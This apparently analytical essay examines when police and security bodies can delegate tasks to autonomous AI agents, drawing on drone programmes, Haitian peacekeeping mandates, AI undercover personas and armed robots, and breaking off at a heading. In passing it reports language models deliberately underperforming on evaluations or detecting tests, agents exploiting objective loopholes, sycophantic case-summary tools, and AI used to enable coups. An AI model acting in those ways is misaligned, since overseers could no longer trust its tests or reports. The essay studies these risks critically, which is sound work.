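# Conditions for delegating bounded public-security tasks to autonomous AI agents

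## What it means to delegate a security task to an AI agent

Delegating a task means handing it over, with some authority to carry it out, while staying answerable for the result. Public security has long worked this way. Legislatures delegate to police forces, police forces delegate to officers and contractors, and governments occasionally send soldiers or foreign peacekeepers to do work the police would ordinarily do. Some police forces have now begun to delegate parts of their work to artificial intelligence (AI) that acts with little human direction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from dividing a job into smaller pieces, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, and so has to settle who is accountable for the outcome.

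In one small, well-documented case, the police department of Knoxville, Tennessee, announced a "Drone as First Responder" programme late in 2026, with twelve docks from which a camera drone can take off within seconds of a 911 call. According to Tom's Hardware's *New semi-autonomous 911 drones will reach nearly all of Knoxville*, the flight to almost any part of the city should take no more than 90 seconds. *Public Safety or Orwellian Future?* (Korda, 2026) reports that the city council voted 8 to 1 for a $9.4 million contract with the equipment maker Axon, covering a dozen drones, body cameras and other gear. The *principal* is the body that hands over a task and remains answerable for it, which in Knoxville means the police department and, above it, the council. The *delegate* is whoever or whatever receives the task.

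A *mandate* is the authorisation that states a delegate's tasks, powers, limits, duration and duties to report. Much of Knoxville's mandate is in the Knoxville Police Department's *Real-Time Information Center SOP* (2026), a standard operating procedure for the unit that flies the drones. The unit flies mainly for active calls and critical incidents, and gives priority to threats to life, fleeing suspects and missing people. Before a launch, staff consider the type of call, the airspace and the weather. They log every flight and list it on a public dashboard, and supervisors review a sample. The procedure also contains *scope limits*, which are bounds on what a delegate is allowed or able to do. Staff may not use the drones for random surveillance or run face recognition on the unit's systems, and the department keeps drone video for only 15 days unless it is evidence. Duration can also be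 a limit. *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls* (Cree, 2026) describes a one-year pilot program in Arizona that covers selected emergencies such as fires, serious crashes and swift-water rescues.

Accounts differ on who decides to launch Knoxville's drones. Korda writes that the drones respond to 911 calls automatically and that a police controller takes over at the scene. Under the department's procedure, last revised in May 2026, trained staff assess each launch and pilot the aircraft. The procedure is the better guide to what the department intended, at least at that date, but this kind of mismatch is typical because people use "autonomous" for several quite different arrangements.

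### Tools, automatic devices and agents

Some police software only advises. Fairfax County Police Department's *Real Time Crime Center Expands AI Powered Emergency Response Capabilities* (2026) describes a system in Virginia that transcribes 911 calls while callers are still speaking, picks out incidents that qualify under the county's dispatch rules and alerts staff, who can launch a drone early. The software affects what people notice and how soon, but dispatchers still evaluate the information and make the dispatch decisions, and no drone launches on the software's output alone.

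A speed camera acts without anyone's approval, but it only takes a picture when a vehicle passes above a set speed. People exercised all the judgement when they chose that threshold, and a court or a motorist can check it afterwards. Automatic drone launches are mostly similar. Motorola Solutions' *Drone first responder*, a vendor's own description, advertises drones that take off as soon as a high-priority call enters the dispatch system. Miami Beach police are piloting a variant for officers who ask for backup during traffic stops, according to CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a technology brief for US police forces. The officer's body camera broadcasts its position, and a drone launches and flies there with nobody at the controls. The system is given a trigger and a destination, and has very little else to decide.

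An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools or machines without a person approving each step. Fernández's *Called 911?* describes a search for a missing 14-year-old boy that St. Louis police joined with two drones on the first day of their drone programme. Department pilots flew the drones over places the boy was known to visit, and an officer on the ground found him. An agent with the same assignment would choose the places itself, divide them between the drones and change the plan after a sighting. It might also query a number-plate database. An agent picks its own next step, so a drone that steers itself around trees towards a fixed address barely qualifies. Chattanooga Police Department's *Drone First Responder Program* rules out agents altogether by promising residents that the programme will not "make its own decisions".

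### A scale of autonomy

There are several levels of autonomy between a pilot using a joystick and an agent acting alone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses five levels, adapted from earlier work by Feng and colleagues, and names each after the human's role. The drone searches in the last column are hypothetical.

| Level | Human's role | What the system does | In a drone search |
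|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Carries out one sub-task on command | A pilot sends the drone to one address |
| 2 | Collaborator | Works back and forth with the human | Officer and software mark up the search map together |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning, pauses to confirm direction | The software drafts a plan and asks which area comes first |
| 4 | Approver | Acts, but waits for approval before consequential steps | The software runs the search and asks before it follows a person |
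| 5 | Observer | Acts alone while a human watches and can intervene | The software runs the whole search and a supervisor can call it off |

Level 4 corresponds to *prior approval*, often called "human in the loop". Level 5 is *supervision with power to stop*, or "human on the loop". The level is a design choice and doesn't measure the system's capability, so owners can use a very capable model at level 1.

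Safin and Balta use a separate scale for what the system can reach, from reasoning over material it is given to making changes in official records that are hard to undo. They suggest that a system should have less access when humans are less available to correct its errors, so an agent that can only read may run almost unsupervised. They present this as a sketch, without a measured relationship to support it, and take their worked examples from public administration. The idea fits policing slightly less well, because a camera over someone's back garden is "read-only" in their sense, but the person in the garden may still object to it.

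Most AI used in police work in 2026 is low on the autonomy scale. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, a July survey of US practice, lists software that drafts reports, summarises case files, reads number plates, matches faces and searches video. It treats "agentic policing", in which one system would combine many data sources and propose suspects, as a future possibility. News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations and proof* (2026) reports that New Jersey forces have used AI on a decades-old missing-child case and on a growing camera network in Trenton. Police are further along with autonomous vehicles and drones. Miami-Dade's sheriff has tried a self-driving patrol vehicle, and by February 2026 more than 1,000 US public-safety agencies held the federal waivers they need for automated first-responder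 drones, though not all had started flying them, according to EFF, a digital-rights group wary of police surveillance. In October Dubai's police discussed wider use of agentic AI under a national aim to transform half of government sectors, services and operations with autonomous AI within two years. *Dubai Police advances Agentic AI plans* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports no results yet.

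### The delegation problem

Every principal runs the risk that the delegate will do something other than what the principal wanted. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, using "agent" for any delegate, human or not. The problem has several components.

Problems with delegation usually start when the parties have different aims. In *When Do UN Peacekeeping Operations Implement Their Mandates?*, Blair, Di Salvatore and Smidt describe how states create an international organisation for a purpose and the organisation then acquires interests of its own. Similarly, in police technology, a council may want fewer burglaries and few complaints, a police chief may want shorter response times, and a company wants to sell equipment. EFF notes that Axon has reported that its drone platform is one of its fastest-growing lines of business.

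Differing aims are less decisive than they look. In the idealised economic model, a principal who knows everything the delegate knows can write a contract that makes it serve her interest anyway. *Relative Principals*, to give the paper its short name, therefore calls conflicting aims neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem: trouble comes from the way incentives combine with unequal information. (The full title is *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026).)

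Before the handover, the principal lacks some knowledge about the delegate, a problem economists call hidden information or adverse selection. A police chief who watches a sales demonstration learns only what the vendor chose to show, and Police1's *AI is coming to real-time policing. What should chiefs be asking?* criticizes forces for traditionally buying technology this way. A city's knowledge can also become outdated. EFF reports that Flock Safety quietly turned its drones into number-plate readers, a change that takes very little extra software.

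A delegate may also act out of sight once it has the task, a problem known as hidden action or moral hazard. Blair and colleagues note that fighting keeps journalists and aid groups away from peacekeeping missions, leaving the Security Council dependent on a mission's own account of itself. The mission can then drift from its mandate without the Council finding out. Drone programmes can drift even when they operate openly. Chula Vista, California, launched one of the first in 2018, and early adopters generally justified the aircraft by citing high-risk incidents such as armed suspects. An analysis cited by EFF found that many of Chula Vista's flights went to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health and loud music. Such flights may well be within the rules, but a city council can only decide whether it approves of them if somebody records each flight and the reason for it.

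Finally, the principals may disagree with one another. On 4 November 2026 the St. Louis police board approved its drone policies by 4 votes to 1, with the mayor casting the only vote against. She objected to the privacy protections, the lack of public participation and the short time for review, and the first drone flew that afternoon, according to STL.News' *St. Louis Police Drone Responds to First 911 Call* (2026). In Middletown, Connecticut, the city approved a trial but the mayor declined to sign the contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *Flock drones with cameras deployed as first responders in some US cities*. Legislatures and aviation regulators also impose their own rules. The vendor steers the machine through settings and updates, and the human operator steers it through the controls, but neither is strictly a principal because neither hands over the task on the public's behalf.

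When instructions conflict, someone or something has to determine which one prevails. In South Sudan, the Security Council told peacekeepers to help extend the state's authority and to protect civilians from abuses by that state. The mission stopped trying to build the state and concentrated on protection. Blair and colleagues say this choice risked the mission's legitimacy with governments that saw state weakness as the cause of the violence, but those governments could at least see that someone had made a choice. An AI agent given two incompatible instructions will also act, but the instruction it follows may depend on a ranking that a developer set months earlier without this case in mind.

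### Soldiers and peacekeepers as comparisons

The record of AI agents in public security is too short to draw many conclusions from. The closest older cases are multinational missions, such as the force for Haiti, and soldiers on police patrols. In both, an authority gave a bounded security task to a body outside the ordinary police and remained answerable for it, and researchers have measured the outcomes.

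Blair and colleagues distinguish *process performance*, the share of mandated tasks that a delegate carries out, from *outcome performance*, the effect on what the task was meant to change, such as civilian deaths. A delegate can do well on the first and badly on the second. Civilians died both near Beni in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and at the UN base of Tongping in South Sudan. Near Beni, peacekeepers reportedly hid in their camps, and violent demonstrations followed. At Tongping, they tried to repel the attackers, and the people sheltering there praised them. Nearly all published drone figures measure process. In a two-month pilot in Fort Worth, Texas, Tom's Hardware reports, a drone answered 162 emergency calls in an average of 112 seconds, arrived first at 76 and let police close 11 without sending an officer. The service was fast, but these figures don't measure whether it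 made anyone in Fort Worth safer.

### What changes when the delegate is software

Armies rely on soldiers' pay, careers and fear of being shot to maintain discipline. An AI agent has none of these. A principal can switch it off or replace it, but the threat of dismissal will not make it more careful, so pay, penalties and lawsuits have to apply to the people who build, buy and run it.

An AI agent's aims come from its training and its instructions. Tomašev and colleagues write that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, and that the problem lies more in badly specified objectives. A system can then score well by exploiting a loophole in its objective. For instance, a dispatch agent trained purely on arrival times might learn to favour trivial calls close to the dock. In a footnote, however, the same paper cites controlled experiments in which language models deliberately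 underperformed on evaluations or detected that they were being tested. This should concern a principal who relies on tests to assess an agent before delegating to it.

A human officer who receives a strange order may question it, and so may a colleague nearby. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a delegate follows without scrutiny. In current AI systems, safety filters and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and the system follows any request that neither one blocks, however odd it looks in context.

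One officer's bad habit mostly affects one beat, but identical copies of an agent can repeat the same error on the same day in every city that runs them. A single correction can then reach every copy. Automated flight already lets one operator handle several drones at once. Agents can also delegate to other agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes supervising agents that pass subtasks to specialised ones and cannot observe the intermediate steps, so the delegation problem recurs inside the system the police bought.

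Software can, however, record its actions far more completely than a soldier can. A principal can require a log of every command, position and query, which would remove much of the hidden action that makes peacekeeping missions so hard to supervise. But someone has to keep the log, and privacy rules can limit how long records are held. Knoxville's 15-day limit on drone video protects residents but also means losing footage that a later inquiry might want. Even a complete log has to be interpreted. The common law expects human agents to tell their principals what matters, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers it reasonable to ask the same of AI agents, but it treats how to establish what such a system "knows" as an open scientific question.

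## Which tasks can be handed over and which should stay with people

Before a police force writes rules for an AI agent, it has to decide whether the task suits one. It can consider whether the task involves coercive power, how much judgement it needs, whether anyone can reverse an error, and whether anyone can check the result. A task can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another, so separate assessments are more useful than a single combined score.

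### Four tests for a task

*Coercive power* is the power to stop, search, detain, arrest or use force against a person. Software can trigger its use. When a number-plate reader reports a stolen car, officers stop the driver, so this test has to cover what usually follows from an output as well as the output itself. The model rules for police AI from the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, cover any system that helps establish who or where someone is, predicts risk, detects crime, or controls a drone or ground robot. They exclude administrative tools such as scheduling software. This scope is sensible for deciding which systems need regulation, but it is too broad for deciding which tasks should stay with people, because it puts a plate reader and an armed robot in the same class.

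A task needs judgement when the right action depends on facts that nobody could list in advance. A machine can detect speeding by comparing a car's speed with the limit, but no measurement settles whether a man reaching into his jacket is about to shoot. Even a very simple machine can be given a task that needs judgement. In a 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, described a German system that releases tear gas when an intruder ignores a warning and walks further into a restricted area. The device makes hardly any decisions, but its task needs judgement because the intruder may be deaf, lost or running from somebody else.

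Errors also differ in how reversible they are. A city can refund a fine. It can release a person it wrongly arrested, but it can't undo the night in the cell or, perhaps, the loss of a job. It can't reverse a death at all. Reversal also depends on someone noticing the error and having an easy way to complain, so an error that is reversible in principle may be permanent for a person who never learns that a machine played a part.

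An officer who gets a plate-reader alert can confirm the number before stopping the car. A prediction that a man will attack his partner is much harder to check, even afterwards. If the police step in and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the intervention worked. *Peelian principles renewed* (Kirchmaier and O'Connell, 2026), a paper from a London workshop of police leaders, academics and technologists, adds that a system can look accurate for the wrong reasons, by matching incidental features of its training data. Such faults may stay hidden unless experts in the field keep looking for them.

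### Estimating the harm

The four answers feed into a simple estimate of the harm a delegate will do:

expected harm = n × q × (1 − r) × H

Here n is the number of actions, q is the share of them that are wrong, r is the share of those errors that somebody catches before they do harm, and H is the average harm from an error that is not caught in time. Tasks that need judgement tend to have a higher q. Tasks that are easy to check have a higher r, and those that involve coercion or irreversible actions have a higher H.

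Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a year and gets 1% of them wrong. If staff catch 90% of those 100 errors, the other 10 do harm. Whether 10 is a lot depends on H, since wrongly holding ten people at gunpoint is far worse than issuing ten wrong parking fines. It also depends on how well people would have done the same work. A fair comparison needs separate values of q and r for human staff, as in this table of hypothetical figures.

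| Who does the work | n | q | r | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, closely checked | 10,000 | 1% | 90% | 10 |
| Human officers, checked by colleagues | 10,000 | 3% | 80% | 60 |
| Agent, after the checkers have relaxed | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| More accurate agent, relaxed checkers | 10,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 10 |
| Agent, closely checked but used five times as often | 50,000 | 1% | 90% | 50 |

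On these figures, the closely checked agent does a sixth of the harm that officers do. If the checkers relax, most of that advantage disappears, and cutting the agent's error rate to a fifth only brings the harm back to its level under close checking. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, warns that an officer may check the first few AI-written reports carefully and then, after dozens of good ones, stop reading closely. Kirchmaier and O’Connell describe the same shift towards passive endorsement when officers review large numbers of AI decisions, such as those on firearms licences. Both accounts rest on professional experience, and neither gives a figure for how far r falls.

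The number of actions matters as well. Agents are quick and cheap, so a force that buys one will probably act more often than before, and total harm can rise even if the error rate per action falls.

The formula does not account for the good that correct actions do, or for reviewers who overturn correct results. It also counts only errors, although a drone that films the right garden still intrudes on the people in it. Because it uses averages, it can hide who is harmed. Kirchmaier and O’Connell describe a police force that adopted a computerised risk assessment for domestic violence because prejudiced officers had been under-enforcing the law against certain groups. Some officers then learned to manipulate the inputs and inflated the scores of particular migrant groups. An overall error rate would not have revealed this. The case also shows that the "human" and "machine" rows of such a table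 are rarely independent.

### Speed cameras and camera drones

A speed camera needs little judgement and is easy to check. It also does well on the other two tests, since it detains nobody and the authority can refund a wrong fine. Its weakness is volume, because a network that issues a million fines a year with a 0.1% error rate sends out 1,000 wrong ones. Many motorists will pay a modest fine to avoid the trouble of contesting it, so making appeals easy may do more good than improving accuracy further.

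A camera drone that answers a call doesn't stop or detain anyone either. Flying to a fixed address takes little judgement, and a force that logs its flights can check each one, but choosing whom to film or follow takes more judgement. The Policing Project divides the task in roughly the same place in its separate rules for police robots. A robot could steer itself around obstacles, but a human would decide where it patrols and how it deals with people, or would at least confirm the software's suggestion. An audit log would automatically record the commands.

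Drone errors are only partly reversible. A force can delete footage, but it can't undo what officers have already seen or done because of it. The harm also depends on the setting. The Spokesman-Review describes a police drone filming a protest, where AI could help officers go through hours of footage in minutes and track a participant long after the march. The same flight over a car crash is far less troubling. A principal would therefore do better to approve particular purposes than to approve drones in general.

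### Overwatch and the AI suspect-chatter

Letting software talk to suspects is a much bigger step. In April 2025 Wired and 404 Media reported on Overwatch, a product from the company Massive Blue that scans social media and other open channels for possible suspects and then approaches them under an invented identity. The Marshall Project (2025) cites it as an example of AI changing how police engage with suspects. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, a hostile account based on those April reports, describes one persona as a shy, bilingual 14-year-old boy called Jason and another as a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen and who writes in the appropriate dialect of Arabic. The targets included human and drug traffickers, but also "college protestors" and "radicalized political activists".

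Overwatch is close to a true AI agent because it picks people out and then talks to them, and both steps need judgement. A persona that poses as an escort may reach a trafficker or a trafficking victim, and the right reply to one could endanger the other. The persona may also talk somebody into an offence. US law allows an entrapment defence when the police induce a crime by someone who was not already disposed to commit it, and whether the persona offered an opportunity or pushed someone into a crime depends on the whole exchange. The persona can't arrest anybody, but its output can lead to an arrest, and a false accusation of seeking sex with a child is about as hard to reverse as any error short of physical injury.

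Outsiders could check very little, although the results should be easy to verify because a text conversation produces a complete transcript if somebody keeps it. When a county supervisor in Pinal County, Arizona, asked about the programme, the sheriff's chief deputy said the details were essentially trade secrets, according to Criminal Legal News. The county also rejected the journalist Koebler's public-records request, titled *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, for training materials and other guidance. Massive Blue wouldn't say which departments used the product or how many arrests it had helped to produce. It is also unclear whether the logs are tamper-proof and whether detectives could leave exchanges out of them.

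The Pinal County sheriff reported no arrests after six months and nearly half a million dollars. Trafficking investigations can be slow, so this is weak evidence that the product fails. But the county's elected supervisors knew only what the product cost, not its error rate, and had no measured benefit. The business has continued, and KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) reported in August on a company offering AI personas to departments across the United States.

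Police can divide this task differently, with software supplying a younger face while a person does the undercover work. Undercover officers in Connecticut use age-regression software this way to pose as minors, according to *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026). The Policing Project would go further for police robots and let only human operators who identify themselves hold two-way conversations through them. Undercover work can't follow that rule as written, because it depends on deception, but a force could still name an officer who answers for every message. Chatting with suspects should stay with people until forces keep complete transcripts and let someone independent read them.

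### Armed robots in Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation, the police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated the charge, killing him. It was probably the first time US police had killed someone with a robot. Officers made every decision, so the robot was an operator's tool, at the bottom of the autonomy scale.

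San Francisco debated the same tactic before any emergency had arisen. California's Assembly Bill 481 requires police forces to get their governing body's approval for certain equipment, and on 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that allowed police to use robots for potentially lethal force in extreme circumstances. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) said the department had no plans to fit robots with firearms. A robot might carry an explosive charge to breach a building or to incapacitate or disorient a violent suspect, and only the holders of three named senior posts, including the chief, could authorise it.

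A week later, after protests at City Hall, the board reversed itself and voted unanimously to ban lethal robots for the time being, sending the question back to a committee, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol the streets* (2022). Robots could still scout dangerous scenes. Oakland's police had wanted to arm robots with shotguns but chose pepper spray after public opposition.

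Some San Francisco officials complained, with some justification, that nothing substantive had changed between the two votes. We can learn something about public consent from the reversal, but very little about safety. Nobody could have put figures into the harm formula, because q can't be estimated from a single well-known US case and H would require putting a number on somebody's life. The remaining tests are clearer. Killing a suspect is irreversible and requires a great deal of judgement, and most of the checking happens after the death.

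One advantage of armed robots is that an officer who is out of range has less reason to shoot from fear. But distance also weakens the usual justification for lethal force, which is an immediate threat to life. If no bystander is in danger, the police can often wait. Heyns similarly argues in his UN report that any police technology that allows officers to moderate force better also raises the standard they have to meet.

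### Heyns on force and the right to life

The harm formula gives the same result whether a person or a machine fires the shot, but Heyns thought the difference mattered, particularly in police work.

1. The police may use only the minimum force that the circumstances of each case require. A state's relationship with people under its protection is very different from its relationship with enemies in war.
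2. To find that minimum, an officer has to consider the individual, including what the person intends.
3. Autonomous weapons may be unable to do this, because they have a limited grasp of human intentions and the subtleties of behaviour. Unmanned systems also generally can't capture anyone, so they lack the usual alternative to force.
4. Force from such weapons therefore threatens the right to life and bodily integrity, even when the weapon is of the "less lethal" kind.

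Heyns' report was cautious in parts, asking for serious consideration of whether autonomous weapons could be lawful in policing at all. He was blunter when he presented it. According to UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, he said that even machines under remote control "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as helping people in need.

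One objection is that step 3 describes the technology of 2014 and may not stay true. Human officers also misread people, and they get tired, angry and frightened. Heyns knew how poor human policing could be. *Laws on the use of force by the police require urgent global reform* (Unwanted Witness, 2014) records that he had examined the laws of 146 states and told the UN Human Rights Council that many did not meet international standards on police force. In his report, he asked readers to imagine unmanned systems confronting striking mine workers. Two years earlier, human officers had shot dead 34 striking miners at Marikana in South Africa.

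This objection shows that human control guarantees very little, but not that a machine would do better. A security force would struggle to test this ethically, since the decisive trial would involve real people and real weapons. Casey-Maslen and Heyns (2021), in *Autonomous Use of Force*, also note that weapons have had automatic features for many years, but machines now make decisions extremely fast, which leaves a human less time to intervene.

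Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asks of such weapons "can they do it?" and also raises a concern about dignity that better technology wouldn't resolve. In the miners' case, force from an unmanned system could look like "less than human treatment" even if it injured nobody badly. A person facing an officer can plead or explain to someone who knows what is at stake. Sceptics will answer that a panicking officer may not listen, and that a machine which killed fewer people would show more respect for life in the way that matters. The disagreement depends on whether people have a claim to human consideration as well as to safety. If they do, a human should decide on each use of force, though a machine might still carry out the decision.

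### Acts that only officials can perform

The legal philosophers Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel made a different argument in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013). It concerned contractors, especially in punishment and war, not computers.

1. Some acts make sense only as acts of the state. If a man locks a thief in his cellar for exactly the right number of months, he has still kidnapped the thief, and nobody has been punished by the state.
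2. An act belongs to the state only if the person performing it defers to the state's view of the public interest, within a practice that political officials can keep guiding.
3. Private contractors stand outside that practice. They work to a contract and use their own judgement where the contract is silent.
4. A contractor can therefore confine people but can't punish them in the state's name, even in a cleaner and cheaper prison.

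Israel's Supreme Court reached a similar result in November 2009, when it struck down a law providing for a privately run prison. The judges held, 8 to 1, that giving a profit-making company power over prisoners violated the prisoners' rights to liberty and dignity, and the majority did not require proof that conditions would be worse.

Critics doubt that the distinction between officials and contractors matters so much. Alexander Volokh, an American law professor, argued in *Privatization and the Elusive Employee-Contractor Distinction* (2012) that public employees also work under agreements, for pay and with aims of their own. Britain and the United States both have private prisons, so the Israeli ruling is far from a consensus among legal systems. Keeping punishment public would also leave inmates worse off if a private prison would have treated them better.

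The argument is harder to extend to AI than it looks. One could say that software, which isn't an official, can't defer to the public interest because it has no views of its own to set aside. But a speeding fine is still a public act when a camera takes the picture, because the camera is an official's instrument. A well-designed agent might also follow official instructions more faithfully than any contractor.

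The argument depends on who settles the questions that the instructions leave open. With a speed camera, officials have settled nearly all of them. When an AI agent picks a step that no official foresaw, its choice depends on training that a private company carried out, often by methods the police can't inspect. The agent then looks more like the contractor. The argument therefore has considerable force against letting a vendor's system decide whom to detain, but little against automation in general. If the argument is right, an official must make that decision, for reasons the official can state and a superior can overrule.

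### Officers who can refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine a rarer and much larger harm, the seizure of a country. They note that nobody can do this alone. Leaders need soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and some of these people may refuse. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Machines that could replace such people would remove the need for their cooperation, and whoever controlled the machines could make them loyal to himself, openly or secretly. Replacing people in coercive posts would therefore remove a safeguard, even if each machine did its everyday work well.

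This argument concerns the total amount of force that a state automates. Six police robots hardly bring a city closer to a coup, and a review of each purchase would reasonably find no danger. But if a national government replaced half its riot police through hundreds of such purchases, the balance of power would change greatly. The four tests look at one task at a time and would miss this, so a legislature would need to track the total across forces.

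One reply is that human refusal is unreliable. Police officers have carried out many unlawful orders. They can also use the discretion that lets them reject bad orders to ignore good ones, as some did when they under-enforced domestic violence law.

Another reply is for developers to design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when a principal orders them, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025). Under their proposal, the law would also place duties directly on the agents, without having to give them rights. They think these safeguards are especially important for agents that exercise government power. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that serve their principals loyally and have no scruples about breaking the law. A human henchman may at least fear prison or have a conscience. Davidson and colleagues also want AI systems that obey the law and refuse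 to help with coups.

If the design worked, it could be more dependable than human conscience, because every copy would refuse the same illegal order and no individual would have to risk a career by going first. But much of the law on force depends on what is "reasonable", which an agent can't look up. The agent also relies on other people for facts, so a commander who tells it that a peaceful crowd is armed may get an unlawful result even though the agent is designed to obey the law. A government could also change the law before giving the order, or retrain the agent.

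AI systems also tend to agree with their users. Laperruque (2026), in *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*, warns that case-summary tools may come to favour investigators' suspicions because people give higher ratings to agreeable software. The risk is plausible, although he reports no measurements from police use, and a system inclined to agree with its commander would be poorly suited to refusing orders.

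Human officers and law-following agents fail in different ways, so a state could require both an agent that rejects plainly illegal orders and an officer who must consent to each use of force. A commander planning something unlawful would then have to get past the software and find willing officers. This only helps while the number of officers stays high, because if one officer can authorise a hundred machines, the commander needs only one willing officer to use them all.

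## What a mandate must say

Once a principal has chosen a suitable task, it has to write down the terms of the delegation. The best-documented examples come from peacekeeping, because the UN Security Council publishes its mandates and researchers have compared them with what the missions did.

A full mandate sets out tasks, powers, limits, duration and duties to report. It also names the authority that issues it, the measures of success and the conditions for ending it. If the delegate may use force, there must also be *rules of engagement*, which are written rules on when and how it may do so.

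### The Gang Suppression Force in Haiti

On 30 September 2025 the Security Council replaced an under-resourced security mission in Haiti with a larger Gang Suppression Force. The vote was 12 to 0, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes Transition of Multinational Security Support Mission in Haiti* (2025). The mandate, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2793* (2025), is much more exact in some parts than in others.

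| Part (paragraph) | What the Council wrote | How exact it is |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing authority | The Council, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it authorise force | Exact |
| Direction and command (7, 8) | A group of states sets strategy; a Force Commander runs operations | Fairly exact |
| Tasks (1) | Six, from operations against gangs to coordination with UN offices | Open |
| Powers (2, 5) | "All necessary measures", plus exceptional powers of arrest | Open, with conditions |
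| Rules of engagement (17) | The force's Special Representative will write them | Left for later |
| Size (4) | At most 5,500 soldiers and police, and 50 civilians | Exact |
| Place (1) | Haiti, with no zones inside it | Exact at the border only |
| Duration (1) | Twelve months | Exact |
| Reporting (5, 10, 13) | Quarterly reports, and notice of any exceptional measures | Exact on timing, open on content |
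| Measures of success (15) | The Special Representative will propose them within nine months | Exact on the deadline only |
| Ending (1, 15) | Expiry, and benchmarks towards an "end-state" | Exact on the date only |

The mandate's exact terms are mostly numbers, such as personnel and dates, while its tasks are much vaguer. The first allows the force to "neutralize, isolate, and deter gangs", with or without the Haitian police. The Council did not define a gang, and a commander could take "neutralize" to mean arresting people or killing them. The force is also supposed to guard places such as ports and hospitals, strengthen Haiti's police and army, help secure elections and aid deliveries, and combat arms trafficking.

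"All necessary measures" is the Council's usual wording for permission to use force. The limits here are international law and the rules of engagement, which had not been written when the Council voted. The Special Representative, who acts for the force, writes them in consultation with the Force Commander and the Haitian government. Paragraph 17 does not require the Council to approve them, so the delegate largely writes the rules for its own use of force.

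Paragraph 5, on arrest and detention, is more carefully worded. The force may take such measures only to prevent loss of life, and they must be urgent, exceptional, proportionate and "time bound". Afterwards, its leaders must notify the Haitian police and update the Council. But the Council set no maximum period of detention.

Seven states, including Kenya, Canada and the United States, make up the Standing Group of Partners, which handles strategy, oversight and political decisions. The Force Commander makes the daily operational decisions. Police forces have a similar arrangement when a board sets policy and a duty commander makes the immediate decisions. This division is worth copying for AI agents, because otherwise it is unclear whether a shift supervisor may widen an agent's task.

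The verbs in a mandate also matter. Di Salvatore, Lundgren and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing the Peacekeeping Mandates (PEMA) Dataset*, coded 41 tasks in the mandates of 27 UN operations in Africa. For each task they recorded whether the Council required it or merely encouraged it, and whether peacekeepers were to monitor, assist or provide security. A mission told to monitor threats to civilians has a different job from one told to protect them physically. In the Haiti resolution the Council "decides" the personnel ceiling but only "notes" that the partner states intend to choose the commander. A police policy that mixes "must", "should" and "may" can leave officers unsure what is required if its drafters did not choose each word deliberately.

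HaitiLibre's *The FRG presents its objectives to the Security Council* reports that the Special Representative, Jack Christofides, submitted objectives, indicators and a timetable on 29 June 2026, just before the deadline. He also gave priority to three of Haiti's ten departments, a geographic focus that the resolution lacked. Some delay was reasonable, since nobody could set sensible targets for a force that barely existed. *ONU renueva el mandato de la fuerza contra pandillas en Haití* (2026) cites the US ambassador as saying that the force had just over 1,500 people in Haiti a year after the vote. It is more concerning that the force, as the delegate, proposed the standard by which others would judge it.

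A delegate in that position may prefer measures it can easily meet. In *Beyond the Output Trap*, De Bard (2026) warns that missions in Haiti tend to report outputs, such as units trained or meetings held, while Haitians care about outcomes. He suggests indicators such as falling displacement, reopened roads and less extortion. He accepts that no single body can claim all the credit or blame for these, so a delegate might resist being judged by them.

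The Council kept some control through the mandate's expiry date. In September 2026 it extended the mandate by only six months, to 31 March 2027, with the same three states abstaining, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026). Infobae's *El Consejo de Seguridad de la ONU prorrogó seis meses la misión* (2026) adds that the Council asked for a progress report every six months, or roughly one per extension. Christofides' target date is 30 September 2028, eighteen months after the mandate expires, so the Council will have to decide on renewal several times before anyone can tell whether the force has met its objectives.

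The case for open wording relies on a commander with enough training and legal responsibility to fill the gaps sensibly, so it is much weaker for an AI agent. Open wording lets a commander adapt, and it probably makes agreement among rival states easier. Blair and colleagues point out that after violence broke out in South Sudan in December 2013, the Security Council took six months to refocus the mission's mandate. A very rigid text would have tied the mission to the wrong job in the meantime. Rigid wording is less of a risk for a city council, which can usually amend a policy faster than the Security Council can.

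### Mandates with too many kinds of task

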